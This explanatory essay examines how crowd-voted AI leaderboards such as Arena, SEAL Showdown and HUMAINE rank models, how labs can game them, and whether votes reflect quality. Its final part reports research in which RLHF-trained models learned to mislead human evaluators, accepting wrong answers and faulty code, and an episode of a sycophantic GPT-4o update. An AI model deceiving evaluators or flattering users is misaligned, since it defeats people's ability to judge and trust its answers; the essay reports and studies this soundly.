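Scale AI knows much more about the people who vote on SEAL Showdown, because it verifies them and limits each to one account. According to Scale AI, in September 2025, 32.3% of these voters were in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Their median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or over.

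Scale AI also reports that 88.6% of users have a college degree, but by its own definition that group includes students who haven't graduated. Its figure of more than half with an advanced or professional degree includes people with a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field. Only 21.3% had completed or enrolled in a doctoral or research programme. The users are still far better educated than the general public.

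About 60% of voters had taken part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking.

Users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, their current model and an opponent both answer, without names. Scale AI favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most:

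chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1))

Here V is the estimated variance of the pair's results and N is the number of times the site has chosen the pair. If two pairs have the same V, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. But the site can show a pair only to someone already chatting with one of the two models, so the actual mix of battles differs somewhat from the mix the formula would produce.

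The ranking corrects for length, formatting and loading time, and for any advantage the current model has from already being in the conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. These corrections may remove some real quality, as Arena's style control may.

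On 20 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led Showdown with 1113 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1094. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1060, although Google led Arena's text ranking ten days later. Without Showdown's corrections, Gemini would have ranked first there too. Correcting for length alone moved it to fourth, because Gemini models wrote the longest answers.

That can't be the whole explanation, since Google also led Arena's ranking with style control on. The two sites' users may have different tastes or ask for different things. Only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts were about code.

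Rankings by age or continent would help to separate these explanations, but Scale AI's technical report has none, although its privacy rule would allow them for any group of at least 100 users. The report compares Claude models with and without extended thinking at different levels of difficulty. The thinking versions did better on hard prompts, but users submitted too few of these to affect the overall result.

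### HUMAINE's recruited voters

Prolific recruited voters for HUMAINE rather than relying on people who selected themselves. They came from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. The version launched in September 2025 covered 27 models and used 21,352 sets of judgments. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a later version with 28 models and 23,404 participants.

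Participants earned £9 an hour and talked about anything they liked. Each message went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose a winner or declared a tie on each of five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

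All but the last came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Prolific combined them into four dimensions.

The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to include ties and the voter's background. For a given voter, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, where ν reflects how often people declare ties on that dimension. With η at 0.2 and ν at 0.22, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and 10% are ties. If η is −0.2 for a voter from another age group, A wins 36% of the time and B wins 54%.

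Some groups will appear to have unusual tastes by chance. To limit this, the model shrinks adjustments, such as those for age, towards zero unless the groups differ consistently. Prolific then weights the groups by their share of the census population. A group that makes up 10% of the population counts for 10% of the result, even if it supplied 20% of the votes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

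The difference could be large. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Gemini ranked first among the older group in both countries. Petrova and colleagues give no average shift for country because their statistical model has no separate adjustment for it.

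Older people also declared ties more often than the youngest group, both overall (12.5% of the time against 9.7%) and on task performance (39% against 32%).

Ranks can exaggerate these differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. But the same problem affects comparisons between political and ethnic groups, so the larger shift between age groups is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because if older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about careers, their rankings could differ even if their tastes were identical.

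Census weights also can't represent people who never take part. A 70-year-old who does paid studies online may want different things from a chatbot than one who doesn't. Prolific didn't balance its groups by education or income either, so HUMAINE can't show whether Showdown's highly educated users have unusual preferences.

Voters declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may be equally safe, but the ties may also reflect the topics, since someone who asks about football or a recipe will rarely see a model do anything untrustworthy. Open-ended votes are therefore a poor way to test the skills on Recall's list that concern conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, however carefully the organisers choose the voters.

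Both companies have a commercial interest in these rankings. Prolific charges researchers for access to its participants, so it benefits if people distrust unpaid crowds. Scale AI sells data and evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind Showdown, or similar data less than 60 days old, but it can still supply similar data that is older. Prolific has released HUMAINE's data, so outsiders can check its analysis.

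### How an average hides a minority

Even a representative vote can hide the needs of a large minority. Suppose 60 of 100 users find model A's tone slightly more pleasant than model B's, while the other 40 write in a mixture of Hindi and English that only B handles well. If everyone votes once, A wins 60 to 40 and its rating is about 70 points higher than B's.

Now suppose each of the 60 would lose 1 unit of satisfaction by using B, and each of the 40 would lose 10 by using A. The total loss would be 400 units if everyone used A and 60 if everyone used B. Vote counts don't measure this difference, because a mild preference counts as much as a serious need.

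A would also lead by 70 points if all 100 users had the same tastes and preferred its answers 60% of the time. A would then be a sensible choice for everyone, whereas in the first case 40 people need a different model.

### Local stability

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. It treats the top of a leaderboard as a committee on which every large group of voters should have a representative.

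In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Each model beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the majority's. Someone in the minority who tries the top three will get their three least favourite models.

Local stability rules this out. A list W of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model x outside it,

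Pr(a random user prefers x to every model in W) ≤ 1/k

In other words, no more than one user in k may prefer the same missing model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if this holds wherever a reader stops. In the example, the 40% prefer f to everything above it:

| Models on the list | Largest share allowed | Share who prefer f to the whole list | Locally stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
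| a | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| a, b, c | 33% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d | 25% | 40% | No |
| a, b, c, d, e | 20% | 40% | No |

Moving f to second place solves the problem, because the top two then include everyone's favourite. However, f is the last choice of 60% of users, so second place no longer means second best, and readers would have to use the leaderboard as a list of models to try. The condition also gives minorities little protection on short lists, since a top two of a and b satisfies it even though 40% of users dislike both.

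To see whether this happens in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users based on about 140,000 votes released by LMArena. They ranked the top 20 models in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user's preferences were a random variation on one of these rankings. When the variations were small, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five violated local stability. With moderate variation only the top five did, and with large variation no list did.

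The violation seems mild in practice. In an appendix to the January version of the paper, Haghtalab and colleagues list the favourite models in each category. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in two of the three largest categories, and those two supplied 30% of the simulated users. The preview ranked only sixth under Bradley–Terry, so a list of the top four or five would omit it, even though 30% exceeds the 25% allowed for a list of four and the 20% allowed for a list of five.

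But the second choices in those two categories were the later Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o, which ranked first and second overall, so most of these users would have found a model they liked at the top of the list. They still count as unrepresented under local stability because, like a vote, it doesn't measure how much they would lose by settling for their second choice.

The proposed alternative builds a ranking in rounds. It chooses models that suit many users, sets aside the users who are now well served, and chooses the next models for the rest. Haghtalab and colleagues tested two versions, one that adds a single model at a time and one that adds groups of increasing size. Both satisfied local stability at every length in the simulation.

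The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a single list of k models, it limits the unrepresented share to slightly more than 16/k. With ten models that limit is just over 160%, and since no share can exceed 100%, it has no effect.

The method also requires voters to make more comparisons. In one run, the version that adds models one at a time needed a median of 5 comparisons per user, and the other version needed 24. Most of Showdown's users have made three or fewer. The site would also have to choose each pair based on the user's earlier answers, so Arena couldn't apply the method to the votes it already has.

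Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a mix of models, chosen to do as well as possible in the group that likes it least. On Arena's pooled votes, the ordinary version of their method picked Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they optimised for the least satisfied language group, the mix also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Such a mix is useful for deciding which models a company should offer its staff, but someone who already knows their own group's favourite would do better to use that model than to draw one at random from the mix.

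### A leaderboard for each prompt

Another approach is to produce many rankings without collecting separate votes for each. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable ranking for SQL, a language for querying databases, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total.

Their method, P2L, predicts the ranking from the text of the prompt. Frick and colleagues took a small language model and replaced the part that produces words with a layer that produces one score for each model on the leaderboard. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. For a prompt z,

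P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)))

P2L uses the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on the prompt. It can score models on a new SQL question because it has learned from votes on similar prompts. To make a personal leaderboard, it predicts the results for all of someone's past prompts and fits one set of scores to them.

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on 41,507 votes held out of training. Its improvement over the overall leaderboard in predicting those votes was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. They also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model P2L expects to do best. In January 2025 the router took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. That lead gives it an expected win rate of about 54% against that model, so choosing a model for each prompt helped modestly.

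However, the leaderboard for a single prompt is hard to check. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a database entry for the released votes, lists 128,287 comparisons of 53 models and notes that different pairs almost never receive the same prompt. The votes can show that P2L predicts well on average, but not that it ranked all 53 models correctly for one SQL question.

P2L also represents differences between tasks much better than differences between people. A teenager and a retired doctor who type the same question about headaches get the same leaderboard. Their past prompts might reveal different interests, but people with the same interests can still disagree about whether an answer should be brief or warm.

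### One ranking or many?

An overall ranking makes the best use of limited votes. A model with 27,000 votes has a margin of error of about ±4 points. Splitting those votes equally among 22 groups would leave about 1,200 in each and widen the margin to about ±19. Arena's top models have such similar scores that most differences between them within a group would be too small to detect. HUMAINE reduces this problem by sharing information between groups, but that works best if the groups have fairly similar preferences.

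A single ranking is also harder to exploit in advertising. With 22 leaderboards, several companies could truthfully claim to be first, each with a different group. And a business that must choose one model for all its customers needs some kind of average, although it should average the preferences of people like its customers.

People choosing a model for themselves have less reason to accept an average, since they can often switch models in a few seconds. When the differences are large, as they were between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on expert prompts, separate rankings are more useful to them despite the wider margins of error.

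The best compromise is probably to keep the overall ranking and add separate ones for groups that have enough votes and clearly different preferences. Arena can already do this by language and type of task. To do it by age, it would have to start asking voters how old they are.

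## Can these rankings be gamed?

A lab can climb a ranking like Arena's without building a better model. It can test several versions privately and publish only the best score, train on more of the site's data than its rivals get, or arrange for people to vote dishonestly. Even when votes are honest, a handful of them may decide which of two nearly equal models comes first.

### The luckiest of ten scores

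Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true Arena score of 1400. It tests each version in private on about 1,200 votes, which gives a margin of error of ±20 points. The scores might come out like this:

1393, 1404, 1388, 1411, 1399, 1416, 1402, 1384, 1407, 1396

A lab might test ten equally good versions of a model, whose scores average 1400, and release the one that scored 1416. Near the top of Arena's text ranking, 16 extra points can move a model up several places. The best of ten equal versions will score about 16 points too high on average, and the inflation grows with the number of versions.

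| Equal versions tested | Average inflation of the best score | Chance that its whole interval is above the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 6 points | 5% |
| 10 | 16 points | 22% |
| 27 | 20 points | 50% |
| 50 | 23 points | 72% |

The versions a lab tests differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better at winning votes as well as luckier. Arena argues that it is good to help labs find their best models. That is reasonable, but luck still inflates the published score, and a rival that tests only one version can't pick a better model or a luckier score.

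Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this on Arena itself. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose language models compete on the site. The study began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles. They disclose this in the paper, but it gave them a reason to look for unfairness.

In March 2025 the researchers submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped, but a lab that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is slightly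 larger than chance would usually produce.

How much a lab can gain this way is less certain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which the gain was about 100 points from ten versions, according to their summary, or about 50 points from twenty, according to their main text. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the size of the gain depends on that spread. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, but the noise in the example above has a standard deviation of only about 10.

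Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A simple calculation for 50 equally strong versions with 3,000 votes each gives a gain of about 14 points, so luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's figure.

In its first reply to the paper, Arena emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases. This answer disappointed Willison, because a lab could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, and the public would never see the other scores.

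### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over private versions began in early April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, as quoted by a reader of the newsletter thezvi, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version reached second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was optimised for conversation and was not the model Meta had made available. A news report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, describes users who were confused because the Maverick they tried seemed no better than lower-ranked models.

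LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also publicly released more than 2,000 battle results and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. Four days later, that version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025).

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it was experimenting with all kinds of versions. Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name on Arena, and the rules didn't explicitly forbid customised models.

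The fall of 30 places makes the public version look worse than it was. The Decoder points out that many models had nearly the same score, and that older Qwen models ranked above the widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the released version ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch's index of benchmark results when it came out. It was a respectable model that Meta had not tuned for Arena's voters. The tuning probably explains much more of the difference in rank than luck does.

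Meta had also tested many versions. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. The method is approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

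In its published reply, Arena doesn't dispute the count but denies that Meta got special treatment. It says any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for, and that large labs test more because they build more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available. Arena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

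### Who receives the data

Labs also get data from private tests. When a developer runs its model on its own servers, it receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from its model's battles. Testing more versions brings in more prompts, and Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

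Singh and colleagues used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, to estimate how much data each developer had received. The table separates open-weight models, which anyone can download, from fully open-source models, whose licences are more permissive.

| Developer or group | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
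| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, and that the paper had reached a figure below 9% by leaving out models such as Llama. But the two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and disagree mainly about which models count as open. Under either definition, a small developer with one open model receives far less data than Google does.

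Part of the inequality came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. It now says public models usually have an equal chance of appearing.

Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. It has since begun keeping a public list of retired models. Retiring models can limit a developer's data and also distort the scores of the models that remain. In one of the paper's simulations, users' requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one of the four models halfway through changed the rank of all four, because the retired model's old battles still counted but it was never tested on the new tasks.

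### What the 112% figure means

Arena's old prompts are useful for training because people ask similar things from month to month. In the conversations Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena has since limited how many copies of its most common prompts count towards the scores, but this doesn't remove prompts that are merely similar.

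To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, on data containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. They tested each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
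|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's summary reports gains of "up to 112%", which is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that had been losing three quarters of its contests drew level with a small Llama model. This is not a rise in Arena score, and no human voted in the contests. The percentage is large partly because the first copy did so badly. The same rise of 26.4 percentage points from a win rate of 50% would be a gain of only 53%.

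Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark with an LLM judge and doesn't represent voting on the site. But Arena's team published ArenaHard, and its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, according to Singh and colleagues. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that Arena data helps a model on Arena, but not of how much it helps. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because large labs have far more of this data. Those labs already train on many conversations from their own products, though, so Arena's data might add little.

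Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned to do well on Arena's kind of prompt without improving more generally. MMLU is a poor test of this, since a model can get better at helping people without knowing more facts. Testing the three copies with voters on another site would be more informative. The HUMAINE rankings offer a little evidence. Google had received almost a fifth of Arena's data, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first among the voters Prolific recruited, who had no connection with Arena. Overfitting to Arena can't easily explain that result.

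### Dishonest votes

Arena hides the models' names, but people can often work out which model wrote an answer, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with help from Arena's developers. They could then vote for a favourite or against its rivals. In a simulation using past votes, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the top of the ranking. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

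In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) also ran simulations, adding votes to a record of about 1.7 million, and found that a few hundred added votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. Both teams warned Arena in 2024, months before publishing, and neither interfered with the real leaderboard.

Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts at manipulation. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would be hard to notice. Traders have a motive as well as labs. They had staked millions of dollars on which company would lead Arena at the end of June 2026, and a few points could decide such a bet.

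The studies discuss several defences:

- requiring voters to log in
- limiting how much each account can do
- blocking automated programs
- looking for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern

Arena already used some of these measures and was adding others. They make manipulation more expensive but can't rule it out, since someone with enough money could hire people to vote. They can also affect honest users, who may ask different questions once they have to log in. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards unlikely results, and it reduced the effect of rigging without eliminating it. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a lower-ranked model, which are needed to correct a score that is too low.

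### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can depend on a few votes even if nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. It then removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores to check that the order changes.

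| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two models that changed places were both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets like these have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry calculation. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss puts it 0.95 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

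Two votes out of 57,477 could change the ranking mostly because the two versions were practically tied. Removing two losses from a model with several thousand battles raises its score by well under one point. A gap that small is not a good reason to choose one model over another, as Arena's margins of error already indicate. But Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was alone in first place even after allowing for the margins, and lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

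MT-bench's rankings were much more robust than Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. Rankings based on NBA results were nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though the winner of a basketball game isn't a matter of opinion.

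Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate the models better, and sending specialised prompts to people who can judge the answers. Confidence ratings would help with near ties, because a vote from someone who hardly saw a difference could count for less, but a dishonest voter would always claim to be certain.

### Arena's current rules

In April 2025, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released version's score as provisional until 2,000 people had voted on that version. Under its current policy, Arena marks a score as preliminary whenever it tested the model anonymously, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove that label.

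New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. In the earlier example, the best of ten versions scored 16 points too high after 1,200 private votes. If Arena keeps those votes in the calculation, the excess falls to about 8 points after another 1,200 votes and to less than 2 points once the total reaches 10,000. But a lab gets most of its publicity on launch day, when the score is most inflated.

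Other rules address the Maverick problem. A lab that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. It must also commit publicly to doing so within two weeks and keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena will remove the model if the released version differs.

Arena still lets developers test as many private versions as its system can handle. It shares the results and conversations with the developer and then removes the models. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models could in principle appear in up to 80%.

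A developer can withdraw a private version at any time, but it can't stop the test of a public model, and Arena will publish that model's score whatever it is. Because developers can still withdraw private versions, the selection problem largely remains. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to a few versions at once, such as three, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

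If Arena published every private score, labs might stop testing early versions, and users would learn little about the finished product from a rejected prototype's score. Arena could still publish how many versions a lab tested before each release. Readers would then know whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27, and labs would have to reveal very little.

### Customers who are also contestants

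Arena sells detailed analyses based on users' votes to the labs it ranks and to other businesses, through a service called AI Evaluations. Its annualized revenue rose from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million in June, but the total doesn't show how much came from AI labs. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the revenue depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring. A large lab unhappy with its treatment could therefore cut its spending quickly.

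Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the $200 million funding round that Arena announced in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena argued at the time that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Credit rating agencies are in a similar position, because the companies whose bonds they rate also pay them.

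None of the studies found that Arena had changed a score for a customer. Doing so would risk its business, since labs and businesses pay for its data largely because people trust the ranking. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect Arena's rules for private testing, which it has a reason to keep generous because private testing is useful to the labs that buy evaluations. Arena's published votes leave out the private tests, so outsiders can't check how it handles them.

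Yupp, founded in 2024, tried much the same business as Arena. It gave people free access to many models and sold AI labs evaluations based on that use. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it hadn't found enough demand for its product, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Labs may have preferred to buy data from Arena because so many people already followed its ranking. If so, new rivals will find it hard to compete, and labs and users who dislike Arena's rules will have few alternatives.

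### Would private evals be safer?

Recall planned to keep the public's evals secret until GPT-5 came out, but the first test of a closed model may reveal them to its developer. To run the test, a platform normally has to send its prompts to the developer's servers, as Arena does. The developer doesn't see the grades, but it can read, for example, a prompt asking for a kind way to tell a patient about a tumour, and train its next model on similar requests. It may promise not to, but outsiders would find that hard to verify.

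A platform can run open-weight models on its own computers, so their developers never see the prompts. Reusing a private set of prompts would therefore tend to favour closed models, whose developers could have seen the prompts when they were first used.

Even if the evals are secret, a lab can game the ranking if it can submit several versions of a model, learn their scores and pick the best. Suppose a private set has 100 pass-or-fail evals, and each of ten equally good versions has an even chance of passing each one. The highest-scoring version will pass about 58 on average, rather than 50. A platform can avoid this by testing only released models and giving each one a single attempt, as Recall appears to have done with GPT-5.

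Private evals also replace the risk of dishonest voters with a risk of dishonest contributors. A lab's employees or admirers could propose evals that suit its model, and would know the contents of any the platform accepted. Duplicate accounts, which Recall's rewards encouraged, would make this easier. A platform could limit the damage by collecting far more evals than it needs, choosing among them at random and accepting only a few from each person. Each set is useful for only about one release, so the public would need to keep writing new evals.

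## Does winning votes mean that a model is better?

Suppose someone asks two models how long they have to appeal against a parking fine. One answers only "28 days". The other expresses sympathy, sets out the steps under clear headings and gives the deadline as 35 days. If 28 is correct and the user doesn't check, the second model could easily win an honest vote. That vote would accurately record which answer the user preferred, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right.

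### What voters reward

Voters on both Arena and SEAL Showdown tended to favour longer answers. A longer answer may also be more complete, so this preference doesn't show that voters choose length over accuracy. To separate the effects of length and accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading and programming problems were correct. The training did not make the models better at the problems, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. After training, the models gave more convincing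 arguments for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tried.

Arena's voters differ from these participants in ways that could make their judgments more or less accurate. They ask their own questions, so they sometimes know the answer, but nobody pays them to look for errors.

Flattery can win approval too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and agreed with them far too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which are much like votes on Arena, and it concluded that these ratings can favour agreeable answers.

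The best-known comparison of crowd votes with expert judgment is in the 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena's design. The experts, who were graduate students, re-judged head-to-head comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, and could look up facts first. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

Some of this agreement between voters and experts is expected, because one model in each pair was much stronger. Two judges who each pick the stronger model 80% of the time, but whose choices are otherwise unrelated, will give the same verdict in 68% of cases. Today's leading models are much closer in strength, so voters and experts probably agree less often about them.

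In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models on the factual accuracy of their answers as well as on votes. Replacing the voters with language models would introduce another bias. Arena reported in September that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's answer in 40 contests out of 100, the same model acting as judge would choose it in about 68.

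### Nine months of models with the same score

In early September 2026, three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the new Fable 5.1, were within three points of each other on Arena's text ranking. Fable 5.1 had only 2,906 votes and a margin of ±11, so the small gap between them could have been due to chance. But by mid-November it had 22,408 votes and 1503 points, according to IT之家, and its successor, Fable 5.2, entered the ranking with the same score.

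The table lists these scores alongside Epoch AI's benchmark index from August. Opus 4.8 was missing from the text ranking for 16–22 November, so its score comes from the following week.

| Model | Available from | Arena text score, November 2026 | Epoch AI's index, with its margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1503 ± 3 | 155.6 (152.3 to 163.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 1501 ± 4 | 156.3 (153.5 to 163.9) |
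| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1482 | 158.3 (154.6 to 165.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1504 ± 4 | 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1503 ± 5 | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1503 ± 9 | Not listed |

On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 is 5.4 points above Opus 4.6, about as far as Opus 4.6 is above GPT-5. The margins overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. On Arena, Fable 5 leads by one point, which corresponds to winning 50.1% of votes.

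Epoch AI and Arena disagree more clearly about Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's best estimate puts it above both earlier Opus models, while Arena puts it about 20 points below them. IT之家 describes Opus 4.8 as mainly a model for agentic programming and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic may have improved it at work that rarely comes up in a chat and made it slightly less pleasant to talk to.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also ranks the labs differently. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points on its index, which puts it first among 74 models with a median of 40. Fable 5.2 was seventh in Arena's text ranking, which three Google models led. Artificial Analysis placed one of those three, Gemini 4 Neon, below Fable 5.2.

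Some of the disagreement may come from the effort setting, which lets users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Epoch AI lists the Claude models in the table at maximum effort, while Arena ranked Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and Fable 5 at "high", one or more steps below maximum.

### Why strong models tie

Most requests may be too easy to separate strong models. If two models both write a good birthday message, the vote depends on taste. A large advantage on hard problems would therefore have only a small effect on the overall ranking. For example, if a newer model won 80% of votes on expert prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and 50% on everything else, it would win 51.7% of all votes, a lead of about 11 rating points.

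A gap of 11 points would still be visible, though. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were one point apart in November, and their margins of error are narrow enough to make a true gap that large very unlikely. So either Fable 5 does not have such a large advantage on expert prompts, or voters slightly prefer Opus 4.6 on ordinary ones.

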